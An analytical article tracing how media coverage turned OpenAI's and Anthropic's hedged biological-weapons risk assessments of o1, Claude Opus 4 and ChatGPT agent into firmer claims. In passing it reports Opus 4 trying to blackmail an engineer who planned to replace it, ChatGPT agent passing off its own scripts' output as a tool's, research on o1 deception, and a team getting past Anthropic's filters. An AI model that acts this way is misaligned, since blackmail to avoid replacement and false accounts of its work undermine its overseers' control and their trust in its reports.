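Most of the other interviews were about different dangers. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, OpenAI's head of preparedness, told The Verge that "we're not there yet" in reference to tests of whether models can act on their own. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing firm Apollo Research, had studied whether o1 deceives people and was not "losing sleep" over the model. The Verge placed a quotation from Hobbhahn beginning "What worries me more" straight after its paragraph on biological threats. The quotation was about future models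 that pursue a goal too single-mindedly, and is not evidence that Hobbhahn had compared that danger with biological weapons.

Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist at the University of Montreal, said that if OpenAI's models had reached medium risk, a law like SB 1047 was more urgent. That California bill would have required the makers of expensive models to reduce the risk of the models being used to develop bioweapons. Bengio was relying on OpenAI's rating and did not offer an independent assessment of o1.

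The later versions left out the condition. Benzinga wrote that Bengio "pointed out the urgency" of such legislation, and Firstpost wrote that experts including Bengio had stressed the need for urgent regulation "in light of these risks". In Firstpost's wording, Bengio appears to confirm the danger, so a reader could easily mistake OpenAI's single rating for two separate judgements. Bengio also discussed the bill with Business Insider, but there the concern was that models might learn to scheme and escape human control.

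DailyAI ended its article by asking whether OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, had just given California's governor, Gavin Newsom, a good reason to sign it. Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of the month, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #42* reported.

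## What happened to Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out the risk from Claude Opus 4?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, it said it could not tell whether the model had reached its CBRN-3 threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards it requires for such models. Several journalists reported the uncertainty accurately. Others treated the safeguards as proof that the model was dangerous, and about a week after the launch a newsletter ran a headline saying that Anthropic's new AI "makes it easier for terrorists" to create bioweapons.

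### What Anthropic announced

Claude Opus 4 was the first model to which Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards. The company called this a "precautionary and provisional action" in its announcement, the opening of which the AI blogger thezvi reproduced in *Claude 4 You*. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had "definitively passed" the ASL-3 threshold. But because the model knew more about weapons-related subjects than its predecessors, "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible for Claude Opus 4", although it had been possible for every earlier model. Anthropic said it needed more detailed study to settle the question.

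Anthropic did rule out the need for the stricter ASL-4 safeguards on Opus 4. It also ruled out the need for ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day.

Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust the provisional protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The blogger thought this was likely and argued in advance that it would show the policy working as intended.

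According to Anthropic's report on the safeguards, the company had also decided to use them before it knew how Opus 4 would perform. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, it decided that its next leading model would have the safeguards even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. Their activation alone is therefore weak evidence about Opus 4. Anthropic's statement that it tried to show the model was below the threshold and could not is more informative.

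Anthropic used the term "ASL-3" inconsistently, which made this harder to follow. Under its policy, ASL-3 is a set of safeguards, but the announcement refers to "ASL-3 risks" and the model's system card to "ASL-3 capabilities", so a reader could reasonably take ASL-3 for a level of danger.

### The evidence behind "cannot rule out"

Most of the tests Anthropic describes in the system card are "rule-out" tests, which can show only that a model is below the threshold. "Rule-in" tests, which can show that a model has crossed it, are much harder to run because they usually require people to attempt realistic tasks with the model's help.

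The best-known result comes from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, which Anthropic reported as a 2.53-fold gain over the internet group.

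Anthropic had judged that a gain of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that a gain of 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it "sufficiently close" to the limit that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

This was reasonable for such a small trial. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points either side of both averages. Moving only the internet group's average to the top or bottom of its margin would change the ratio from 2.53 to about 1.7 or about 5.3, so the trial is compatible with either a reassuring or an alarming result. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the 2.53-fold gain as "enough to trigger" ASL-3, which suggests that the gain exceeded a limit when it was actually below it.

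The upper limit is puzzling too. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, pointed out that five times 25% is 125%. Anthropic's alternative marker, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would have required a score of 105% if it means 80 percentage points. Unless scores could exceed 100%, the trial could fail to rule out the risk from Opus 4 but could not have placed the model above the upper limit, however good the plans were.

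The participants only wrote plans, and every plan had critical failures. Anthropic called written trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real attempts, which also depend on hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. In a September 2025 post, *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, Anthropic added that participants with the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, made substantially fewer critical failures than the internet group.

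Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days questioning the models, in both helpful-only and standard versions. For Opus 4 they noted "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway". But the model made critical errors "that would have prevented real-world success for many actors". The words "many actors" leave open whether some people could have overcome those errors.

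| Test | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition planning, compared with the internet group | 2.53 times | 1.70 times | Acceptable up to 2.8, significant added risk from 5 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | Below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.72 | 0.635 | Below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in |
| Questions about biological weapons answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | Concern from 27 of 33 |

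The two virology tasks tested whether a model using software tools could complete long design and protocol work. On the first, the best of Opus 4's five attempts scored above the line Anthropic had set for ruling a model in. This is probably the most worrying of the biology results, and Anthropic wrote that the two tasks' scores raised its level of concern. It did not conclude from one task that the model had crossed the threshold. The knowledge questions gave less cause for concern, since Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of them, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had, though Anthropic thought the grading unreliable.

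Ho and Berg examined eight AI companies' biology tests and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that chatbots can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They thought this was largely because the tests reveal little either way. Since the danger was plausible, they considered Anthropic's precaution largely justified.

### Kaplan's two statements to *TIME*

*TIME* had an exclusive interview with Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the magazine published its article on launch day before Anthropic had posted its own announcement, took it down, and restored it shortly after the announcement appeared.

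Perrigo's headline, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, is accurate and does not mention weapons. The article opens with the claim, credited to Kaplan, that the latest models "might be capable of helping would-be terrorists" make biological weapons or start a pandemic. "Might" preserves the uncertainty, but "Today's newest AI models" is too broad because Anthropic had just cleared one of them, Sonnet 4.

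In the fourth paragraph, Perrigo reports that Opus 4 did better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Perrigo then quotes Kaplan as saying that "you could try to synthesize something like COVID" or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

That remark goes further than the system card in several ways. The people in Anthropic's trial wrote plans, whereas Kaplan talked about synthesizing a virus. His "you" sounds like any customer, but the participants had a version of Claude without safeguards. "Our modeling" could suggest that Anthropic had simulated someone making a virus. Kaplan was more likely referring to the probabilistic model that, according to the system card, Anthropic uses to estimate what its test results would mean in the real world. Anthropic wrote in the card that it was "not sure" how those results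 translate to the real world. A pandemic was a fair example for Kaplan to choose, since Anthropic's biology tests concentrate on the threats with the largest consequences.

The other statement comes three paragraphs later and is at least as clear as anything in the announcement. Kaplan said Anthropic prefers to be cautious when it is unsure whether it can rule out the risk of "uplifting a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh", the Oklahoma City bomber. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", he said, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

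Perrigo introduced the statement less well, writing that Anthropic was "not entirely certain" that Opus 4 posed severe risks. That wording usually implies that the speaker thinks the claim is probably true, but Anthropic had not said which answer it thought more likely. Perrigo also described the trials as measuring help for a novice "attempting to create a bioweapon", although the novices were writing plans. The article makes clear that the novices used a model without the usual constraints, and that Anthropic might lower the protections after further testing.

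### The sentence that travelled

Other writers mostly repeated the remark about COVID. Obsolete quoted it, called it "striking", and left out Kaplan's denial that Anthropic knew the model was risky. The article still conveyed the uncertainty by quoting the phrase "precautionary and provisional action" from the announcement.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #56* (2025) included no such correction. It reported Kaplan as saying that "malicious actors could use Opus 4" to try to make a virus like COVID, but the direct quotation began only at the word "try". The paraphrase turned Kaplan's "you could try" into a statement about what malicious actors could do with this model. The quotation still ended in "might be possible", but the newsletter placed it under a statement that Opus 4 "exhibits hazardous dual-use capabilities", and called Opus 4 the first Anthropic model to "meet"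 ASL-3. It also reported a "clear uplift" in the planning trial without mentioning that the gain was below Anthropic's limit or that every plan had failed somewhere.

Coffey then repeated the quotation in *AI Endgame*, a newsletter that campaigns for AI regulation. Coffey credited the Center for AI Safety and copied its version, including the misspelling of Kaplan's first name. According to the headline, the new model "makes it easier for terrorists to create bioweapons or engineer a pandemic". The opening sentence of the *TIME* article contains the phrase "might be capable of helping would-be terrorists create bioweapons or engineer a pandemic". Coffey removed the "might" and told readers that a "hair-raising prediction" had quickly become a reality.

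Steven Adler, who used to lead tests of dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, also strengthened the claim a week after the model's release. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, first wrote correctly that Anthropic "can't rule out" significant help for relatively ordinary people. Two paragraphs later, he wrote that "Anthropic has now concluded that extreme harms are possible", citing Kaplan's McVeigh example. Kaplan had used that example to explain which risk the company could not rule out.

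The word "possible" probably made this shift easier. It can mean that something has not been ruled out, which was Anthropic's position, or that someone is able to do it, which Anthropic had not established. Adler then wrote of Anthropic "crossing this threshold", which fits only the second meaning. Later in the article, Adler does consider whether Anthropic might be mistaken about the risk, and whether laboratory materials might be a bigger obstacle than knowledge.

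Adam Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI found a way around the new filters in a six-hour test, wrote that Anthropic "thought Claude 4 could provide significant uplift to terrorists". He, too, presented a risk that Anthropic had said it could not rule out as something the company believed, and he applied the claim to both Claude 4 models rather than to Opus 4 alone.

The English edition of the Spanish technology site Xataka is the exception. Pastor, in *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail and Create Biological Weapons*, quoted both of Kaplan's statements in consecutive paragraphs and put the denial under the label "Better safe than sorry". The headline is much worse, because it has AI models creating the weapons, the same error as in Firstpost's headline about o1. It also combines the weapons with an experiment in which Opus 4, acting as an assistant at a fictional company,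 tried to blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it. The article presents ASL-3 as Anthropic's response to the blackmail, although the company had activated it because of the risk from weapons.

### "Level 3" as a danger rating

Some of the strongest versions did not depend on Kaplan. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* said Anthropic considered Opus 4 so powerful that the company was classifying it as Level 3 on a four-point scale, "meaning it poses 'significantly higher risk'". The article attributed the ranking largely to the model's "capability to enable renegade production of nuclear and biological weapons". Neither sentence mentions that the classification was a precaution, so Anthropic appeared to have found a capability that it had only failed to rule out.

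The word "nuclear" is also misleading. The threshold covers nuclear weapons, but the findings Anthropic gave for its uncertainty about Opus 4 concerned biology. Anthropic leaves testing its models for nuclear risks to a US government agency and does not publish the results.

A change in Anthropic's policy helps explain the error. In the original 2023 policy, the company referred to ASL-2 as its "current system" and ASL-3 as the "next level of risk", so the levels sorted models by danger. Anthropic revised this in October 2024, and a spokesperson told Obsolete that the levels now correspond to increasingly strict safety measures. Pastor still explained ASL-3 as a class of systems that significantly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and Axios used the label the same way.

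Obsolete accused Anthropic of abandoning a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Whether Anthropic had "reached" ASL-3 depends on whether that means having a model with the dangerous ability or having applied the safeguards. Obsolete's main text correctly describes the company as "treating" Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model, but its subtitle says that Anthropic released a model "it classified as risky". Kaplan had expressly declined to classify it that way.

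The Stack, a technology news site, repeated the phrase about "significantly higher risk" and said that Level 3 applied to both new models, although Sonnet 4 had stayed at ASL-2. But its reporter had also read the system card, quoted the critical errors and concluded that "the risks remain low". Part of the evidence for this was that Opus 4 did about as well as its predecessor on computational and creative biology tests. Anthropic used those tests for the ASL-4 threshold, which concerns state weapons programs, so they could not show that the risk from novices was low. Anthropic had not said whether that risk was low or high.

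By June, *Fortune*'s summary no longer mentioned that Anthropic had placed Opus 4 in the third level as a precaution. *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development* (Nolan, 2025) mentioned Opus 4 as background and explained that models in that level "meet more dangerous capability thresholds" and are powerful enough to pose significant risks. This implies that Anthropic had concluded Opus 4 met those thresholds, when it had chosen the third level because it had not determined whether the model did.

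### Reports that kept the uncertainty

The business channel CNBC kept Anthropic's hedge in very little space. One of the three summary points at the top of its story, which NBC DFW carried, was that Anthropic "hadn't determined if Opus 4 had crossed the benchmark" but was taking precautions. The third paragraph repeats this, so even someone who stopped reading there would have understood the company's position.

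The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic releases Claude 4 with new safety measures targeting CBRN misuse*, mentioned the safeguards but made no claim about the model's ability. The article called their activation "a precautionary move" and reported that it remained unclear whether Opus 4 strictly required ASL-3. The computer review site Notebookcheck summarized Anthropic's reasoning in one sentence, writing that the company had acted "as a precaution" because it had "not yet ruled out the possibility" that someone could jailbreak the model and use it to create weapons.

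| Version | What it claims about the model | Says the question was open? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's announcement | Anthropic cannot clearly rule out the risk | Yes |
| Perrigo, opening | New models might be capable of helping terrorists | Yes, further down |
| NBC DFW (CNBC) | It may or may not have crossed the benchmark | Yes |
| The Decoder | It may not strictly need ASL-3 | Yes |
| Pastor, headline | AI models could create biological weapons | Only in the article |
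| Axios | It poses significantly higher risk | No |
| Center for AI Safety | It meets ASL-3, and malicious actors could use it | No |
| Nolan | It belongs to a class that meets dangerous thresholds | No |
| Coffey, headline | It makes bioweapons easier for terrorists to create | No |

### How much of the change came from Anthropic

Kaplan made Anthropic's claim more frightening, but not more certain. He himself shifted the subject from written plans to synthesizing a virus and brought up COVID, so reporters did not have to exaggerate. Someone in his position, giving an exclusive interview on launch day, could expect others to repeat the most vivid sentence. Anthropic is therefore largely responsible for the image of a terrorist making something like COVID with Claude's help.

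Other people dropped the word "might". The same article included Kaplan's denial that Anthropic knew the model was risky, and the announcement was available to everyone who wrote after the launch. The Center for AI Safety quoted one of Kaplan's statements and omitted the other, and Coffey then strengthened the one it quoted. Without the interview, both newsletters would have lost their best line, but Axios and *Fortune* would probably have made the same mistakes, because they read a safeguard level as a judgment about the model. Anthropic contributed to those mistakes by using "ASL-3" loosely.

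The Stack suggested that a cynic might see "marketing utility" in such warnings, and a frightening interview does advertise a powerful model. But Anthropic also announced that it might later withdraw the safeguards as unnecessary, which a company that mainly wanted to exaggerate would probably not have done. Kaplan also told *TIME* that Anthropic was worried about the effect of the measures on customers.

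Anthropic's later statements about Opus 4 remained cautious. In its September post, Anthropic again called the activation "precautionary" and placed AI and biological risk among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios". It saw "clearer warning signs" in the planning trial than in a 2023 experiment. But it also disclosed that a 2024 laboratory pilot, with an earlier version of Claude and only eight people, had found no evidence of uplift on basic tasks. All the participants did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so the pilot could not show whether AI helps. Their results also gave some reason to doubt that laboratory skill is as large a barrier as many experts believe.

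Anthropic's wording changed with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported that the company applied ASL-3 protections "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities". That is much closer to what Axios had written about Opus 4 nine months earlier, when Anthropic was still saying that it could not rule out the risk.

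## How did OpenAI's "on the cusp" and "treated as High" turn into a stated ability?

Anthropic explained its position on Claude Opus 4 in a single announcement, while OpenAI reached a similar position in steps during 2025. In February and April, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create a known biological threat. In June it predicted that their successors would have this ability, and in July it released ChatGPT agent with the safeguards it requires for models that do. OpenAI did not write in any of these statements that a model had the ability, but several journalists wrote that one did, and some attributed the claim to OpenAI.

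### "On the cusp"

In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web in many steps and writes a report on what it finds. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* gave it the same "medium" rating as o1 because it, too, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The card also included a new warning that several biology tests indicated OpenAI's models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known threats. Providing that help would cross OpenAI's high threshold, which the company expected models to do "in the near future".

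A model on the cusp of an ability does not have it yet. But OpenAI did not say how far away the ability was, and it was writing about "our models" in general, not deep research specifically. A writer can also easily distort the phrase by cutting "on the cusp of being", which leaves models "able to meaningfully help novices". New York lawmakers later used the phrase to argue for a state AI law.

The test results gave mixed support. On ProtocolQA, the 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols that OpenAI had also given to o1, deep research scored at most 28%, below the median scientist's 42%. On 350 multiple-choice questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, a version without safeguards scored 62%, above the human average of 40%. But every model OpenAI tested beat that average, including GPT-4o, which the company had rated "low" for weapons risk, so beating it is little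 evidence of how close a model is to the threshold.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, from April, has almost the same passage. It comes a page after the Safety Advisory Group's decision that neither model reached High, so anyone reading the card in order would already know this. One result came close to supporting a stronger claim, because a helpful-only version of o3 with web access scored 43% on ProtocolQA, one point above the median scientist. By July, OpenAI had lowered that figure after doing more to exclude answers the model might have found online, and every model was below the median again.

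*o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, by the blogger thezvi, summarized the April warning by calling o3 "on the cusp of having dangerous capabilities". This summary omits the warning's references to novices and known threats, but it keeps the most important point, that o3 did not yet have those capabilities.

OpenAI's April card still refers to "our high risk threshold", a phrase from February, although the new framework's levels measured only capability. A capable model with good safeguards might pose little risk. Many journalists later wrote "high risk" where the framework has "High capability", and they could have found the phrase in OpenAI's card.

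### The June forecast

In a June 18, 2025 blog post about preparing for more capable models, OpenAI wrote that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High in biology, and that current ones such as o3 "remain below" the threshold. It acknowledged that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. It was also investing in laboratory studies of how well novices perform harmless tasks with a model's help.

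The company was less clear about who would get that help. The main text refers to "people with minimal expertise", while a footnote refers to novices with "basic relevant training". A reporter who skipped the footnote could reasonably have pictured someone with no training.

Axios published *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* the same day. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that he expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach the High level. The headline is clearly a forecast, but "imminent" was firmer than anything OpenAI had said, since Axios also reported that the company had given no exact timeframe. Still, OpenAI applied the High label to a model four weeks later.

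Axios then added a "Reality check" paragraph, the most careful part of the June coverage, which clarified that OpenAI was not necessarily predicting new types of bioweapons. Heidecke said the company was more worried about "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with". Axios also specified that the concern was about models "without mitigations". But it explained "novice uplift" as help for people "without a background in biology", which is a lower bar than OpenAI's definition sets.

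Nolan wrote *Fortune*'s version the next morning, mostly from the Axios interview and the blog post. Nolan kept the forecast intact, writing that the "next generation" of models could pose a higher risk. The article's description of who might get help changes from "no scientific background" in the summary to "little to no scientific expertise" in the first paragraph and "limited scientific knowledge" further down. Only the last is close to what OpenAI meant. Nolan also called High OpenAI's "highest risk tier", but Critical is higher.

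A smaller error grew from one outlet to the next. Heidecke had told Axios that systems for detecting and preventing harmful use needed "near perfection", because even a very low failure rate would not be good enough. In *Fortune*, Nolan presented the remark as a call for "highly accurate testing systems". That evening, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological weapons development* (2025) reported that Heidecke said the only solution was more accurate testing of new models before release. SiliconANGLE credited Axios, but the shared mistake and several matching phrases suggest that its writer also used *Fortune*.

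SiliconANGLE also kept the forecast, writing that the next generation "could be used to facilitate" weapons development. But it overstated Heidecke's reassurance by reporting that OpenAI "isn't worried" about completely unknown weapons. Heidecke had said that "we're not yet in the world" where models create them, which leaves open that they might later.

Futurism made the opposite mistake about the same remark. Its article opens by accusing OpenAI of "bragging" that its future models "may be capable of building brand-new bioweapons". The article corrects this only several paragraphs later, when it quotes Heidecke on why the company was more worried about known threats.

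ZME Science, a popular science site, turned OpenAI's forecast into a claim about the present. Its writer first reported correctly that OpenAI's next generation of models "will likely reach" High. In the next paragraph, the writer said the company was "basically acknowledging" that "AI can help amateurs with no formal training create potentially dangerous bioweapons". OpenAI had not acknowledged this about existing AI, and had said in the same blog post as the forecast that o3 was below the threshold. "Basically" marks the sentence as the writer's interpretation, but a reader would still conclude that OpenAI had confirmed a present danger.

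The ZME writer also described asking ChatGPT how to edit viruses with simple technology and getting a guide. This is weak support for the article's use of the present tense, because the article gives no evidence that the guide was accurate or that an amateur could have used it. OpenAI's policy at the time also allowed general answers to biology questions with legitimate uses.

| Version | When | Who gets help | Kind of threat |
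|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, blog post and interview | Future | Novices with basic relevant training (footnote) | Known |
| Axios | Future | People without a background in biology | Known |
| Nolan | Future | People with anything from no scientific background to limited knowledge | Known |
| SiliconANGLE | Future | People with relatively little scientific knowledge | Known |
| Futurism | Future | Amateurs | New in the opening, known further down |
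| ZME Science | Present | Amateurs with no formal training | Known |

Jackson, whose headline kept "may", was also the most exact about novices. Jackson wrote that OpenAI expected its upcoming models to reach High, and that "this means" they "could" help "novice actors with basic relevant training". The definition fits here because it explains what OpenAI was predicting. A month later, Nolan used nearly the same construction about a product already on sale.

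### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High

In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it had "decided to treat this launch as High capability" even though it lacked definitive evidence that the agent met the definition. It explained that earlier models were already "on the cusp" and that the agent was slightly better. Each recent gain might look minor on its own, but OpenAI believed that "steps like these can move the model across the High capability threshold".

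This is a good argument for acting early. If a company adds safeguards only when a new model is clearly more dangerous than the last one, and each release is only slightly better, it never has an obvious occasion to act, even though its tenth model may be far more capable than its first. Adding safeguards a little below the suspected threshold avoids this problem. But the argument doesn't establish where the threshold is. OpenAI's "can" means that enough small steps will eventually cross it, and the company did not say that the agent had crossed it.

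The results in the card were mixed, which is roughly what one would expect from a model near a threshold.

| Test | ChatGPT agent's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | Best of the models tested | Below the median scientist (42%) and the experts' consensus score (54%) |
| Virology troubleshooting | No better than earlier models | Every model beat the human average of 40% |
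| Know-how that seldom appears in print | Between the two expert scores | Experts' consensus 80%, 80th-percentile expert 63% |
| Ten hard literature questions | 4 correct | o3 averaged 1.5 |
| Designing new biological threats | No significant uplift found | Existing resources |

The ten literature questions came from World-Class Biology, a test SecureBio built from problems only a few scientists could solve. SecureBio picked these ten because they depended on thorough searching and o3 usually got them wrong. The comparison was therefore suited to showing whether web research helped where o3 was weak. It is much weaker evidence about ability in biology generally, even though it looks like the clearest sign of progress. The sample is also small. If the agent had one try at each question and was no better than o3, it would still get at least four right about 5% of the time.

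On other tests SecureBio found little or no advantage. The agent failed the same hard virology questions that o3 did. It scored below o3 on two sets of questions about pathogens and molecular biology. However, the product had apparently changed during testing to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of doing long research. When the agent could not install a biology design tool, it wrote its own substitute scripts and passed off their output as the tool's.

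There was also evidence for concern. SecureBio reported that the agent was more accurate than o3 at identifying the most effective ways of causing harm. Two of its virologists questioned the agent for about ten hours and found that it could combine background knowledge, experimental design and practical help in one answer. SecureBio thought the agent's ability to gather and analyze many sources gave it some qualitatively new capabilities that would be useful to a malicious person.

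OpenAI also had seven biosecurity experts each spend three to five hours with a helpful-only version of the model. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 and saw "substantial potential" for it to improve what users could do. But they thought the main beneficiaries would be graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skills and judgement. The model also made mistakes that could set back even "semi-experienced actors by months" and cost them thousands of dollars.

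These were expert opinions, and nobody compared novices who had the agent with novices who had only a search engine. The opinions also support a stronger claim about people with laboratory experience than about the novices in OpenAI's threshold. Both limits are good reasons for OpenAI to have said it lacked "definitive evidence". It had evidence of risk, some of it worrying, but no direct test of what the threshold describes, and studies of novices came later.

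### *Fortune*'s headline and its explanation of "High"

Nolan's headline in *Fortune* the next day was that OpenAI warned the agent "has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development". OpenAI had not warned that the agent had the ability to help novices do this. Replacing "has the ability to" with "may" would have made the headline accurate and three words shorter, so a lack of space can't explain the change.

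The headline is defensible if "aid dangerous bioweapon development" means only helping experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. ChatGPT agent could do that, but so could several earlier products, and OpenAI had been reporting this ability since o1, so it was hardly news. Nolan clearly meant something else, because the article explains the agent's ability entirely in terms of novices.

In the second paragraph, Nolan writes that the agent is the first product OpenAI has classified as having a "high" capability for biological risk. In the next sentence, which begins "This means the model can", Nolan applies OpenAI's definition of High as if the company had found that the agent met it. That wording would have been correct if OpenAI had made such a finding. But the classification was precautionary, so "This means" should have introduced something like "OpenAI is applying the safeguards it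 would use if the model could help novices".

OpenAI's framework lists an "Associated Risk of Severe Harm" beside each capability threshold. Nolan then reported from the framework that terror attacks by non-state groups could become "more likely and frequent", which is the harm OpenAI's safeguards are supposed to prevent. Nolan applied this risk to the agent, which gave readers the impression that the product had the ability in the definition and might already be making attacks more common.

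The article's opening and the summary above it are more cautious than the headline. Nolan wrote in the first sentence that the product would help someone make spreadsheets, book travel and, "just maybe", build a biological weapon. The summary said researchers had found that the model "could also potentially" help novices. Later, Nolan reported that OpenAI called the classification a "precautionary approach" and that Keren Gu, a safety researcher there, said the company lacked definitive evidence. A careful reader would therefore read in one paragraph that the model can help novices and in another that OpenAI did not know.

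OpenAI's staff had also used looser wording on social media than in the card. Gu and Boaz Barak, who works on safety at the company, both wrote that OpenAI had "classified" the agent as High, while the word in the card is "treat". Gu explained that OpenAI uses the label for a model that could significantly lower the barriers to misuse, even if the risk isn't certain. By that definition, "classified as High" is accurate. But few readers of *Fortune* would have seen Gu's explanation, and the framework's own definition doesn't allow for that uncertainty.

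### Barak's two statements

At the launch, Barak wrote that some people think models only provide information anyone could find through a search. That may have been true in 2024, Barak wrote, but it "is definitely not true today". Barak added that, based on the tests and the experts' views, "the risk is very real".

Barak conceded in the next sentence that "we can't say for sure" whether the model could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but argued that releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The two statements are compatible because a risk can be real when the harm is only possible, just as a house near a river has a real risk of flooding even if nobody can say that it will flood.

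Barak's remark about search goes somewhat beyond what the card reports. Several experts thought the agent could compress days of research into minutes, which a search engine alone doesn't do. But OpenAI had not run a controlled comparison with web search, and the outside experts who tested whether the agent could help design new threats found no significant advantage over existing resources. "Definitely" was Barak's judgement of the evidence as a whole, not a test result from the card.

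Nolan quoted both statements in consecutive paragraphs. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk, Strengthens Safety Measures* kept only the first, ending Barak's quotation at "definitely not true today". It also presented the social media post as something he had told *Fortune*. Without the second statement, the quotation gave no sign that OpenAI was unsure.

The rest of the article goes further than *Fortune* did. IBTimes UK reported that testing "revealed" that the agent could help non-experts carry out harmful actions, and that internal tests and outside audits had "confirmed the model's ability to provide step-by-step assistance" that could simplify making a biological threat. OpenAI had announced no such confirmation. IBTimes UK did include a version of the company's caution, but it wrote that there was no direct evidence that the model "has enabled" severe harm,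 which concerns what had already happened rather than what the model could do. Nobody had suggested that a product launched that week had caused a biological attack, so the denial did not usefully reassure readers.

### Semafor's half of a sentence

Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) is only a few sentences long, and its errors are less obvious because almost every word about the classification comes from OpenAI. Semafor correctly reported that the company was "treating" the model as High. The reason it gave was that the agent could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm".

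In OpenAI's sentence, those words follow "we do not have definitive evidence that this model could". Semafor replaced that opening with "because it could potentially". The new wording still expresses doubt about the model's ability, and OpenAI did act because it could not exclude the possibility. But it leaves out that OpenAI had looked for definitive evidence and didn't have it. Readers might also take "potentially" to mean that the model has the ability but nobody has misused it yet.

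Semafor also added an example that OpenAI had not given, "such as designing a virus or other biological weapons". OpenAI's High threshold concerns known threats, while help with designing new ones falls under its Critical threshold. The expert testers had also found no significant uplift in designing new threats. The example therefore tied OpenAI's warning to an ability that the company's own card gave reasons to doubt.

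Semafor probably took the clipped quotation from Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, which it cites. Transformer opened by saying that OpenAI had released a product that might "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", and Semafor's quotation starts and ends at the same words. Both also used holiday planning as their example of what the agent does.

Transformer printed OpenAI's full sentence a few paragraphs later. It reported the score of four out of ten and said that the agent performed about as well as o3 on other tests. It also quoted the experts' view that the agent could substantially help people with laboratory experience, though it left out the mistakes that could set them back months. Readers of the newsletter could use these details to correct the impression its opening gave, but Semafor repeated the opening without them.

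### Versions that kept the doubt, and one that exaggerated it

The Nuclear Threat Initiative had the clearest short explanation, in Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. Teran used the word "means" to explain the label, as Nolan did, but followed it with OpenAI's belief that there was "a risk" rather than a claim about what the model can do.

Teran had a reason to keep the uncertainty, because the article praises OpenAI for acting early, and a precaution is more impressive if the company took it before it had proof. Teran later commended OpenAI for using the High label "even without definitive evidence of risk". That wording is slightly too cautious, since OpenAI had reported plenty of evidence of risk and lacked only definitive evidence of the ability. Still, readers would not mistake it for a finding that the agent can help someone build a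 weapon.

Teran also reported OpenAI's view that making a weapon would take weeks or months of repeated questions. OpenAI had designed its monitoring to detect that pattern. This matters for judging the headlines because a released product includes the monitoring as well as the model.

The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, avoided the problem by quoting OpenAI's sentence in full. Most news articles could have done the same, because the sentence is no longer than many of the paraphrases.

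Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT agent Bringing Agentic Capabilities to the Masses* made OpenAI's statement more reassuring than it was. It reported that OpenAI had "no evidence to suggest" that anyone could use the agent to create severe biological harm. By leaving out the word "definitive", it presented inconclusive evidence as no evidence. Anyone relying on it would have been surprised by what SecureBio and the seven experts had found.

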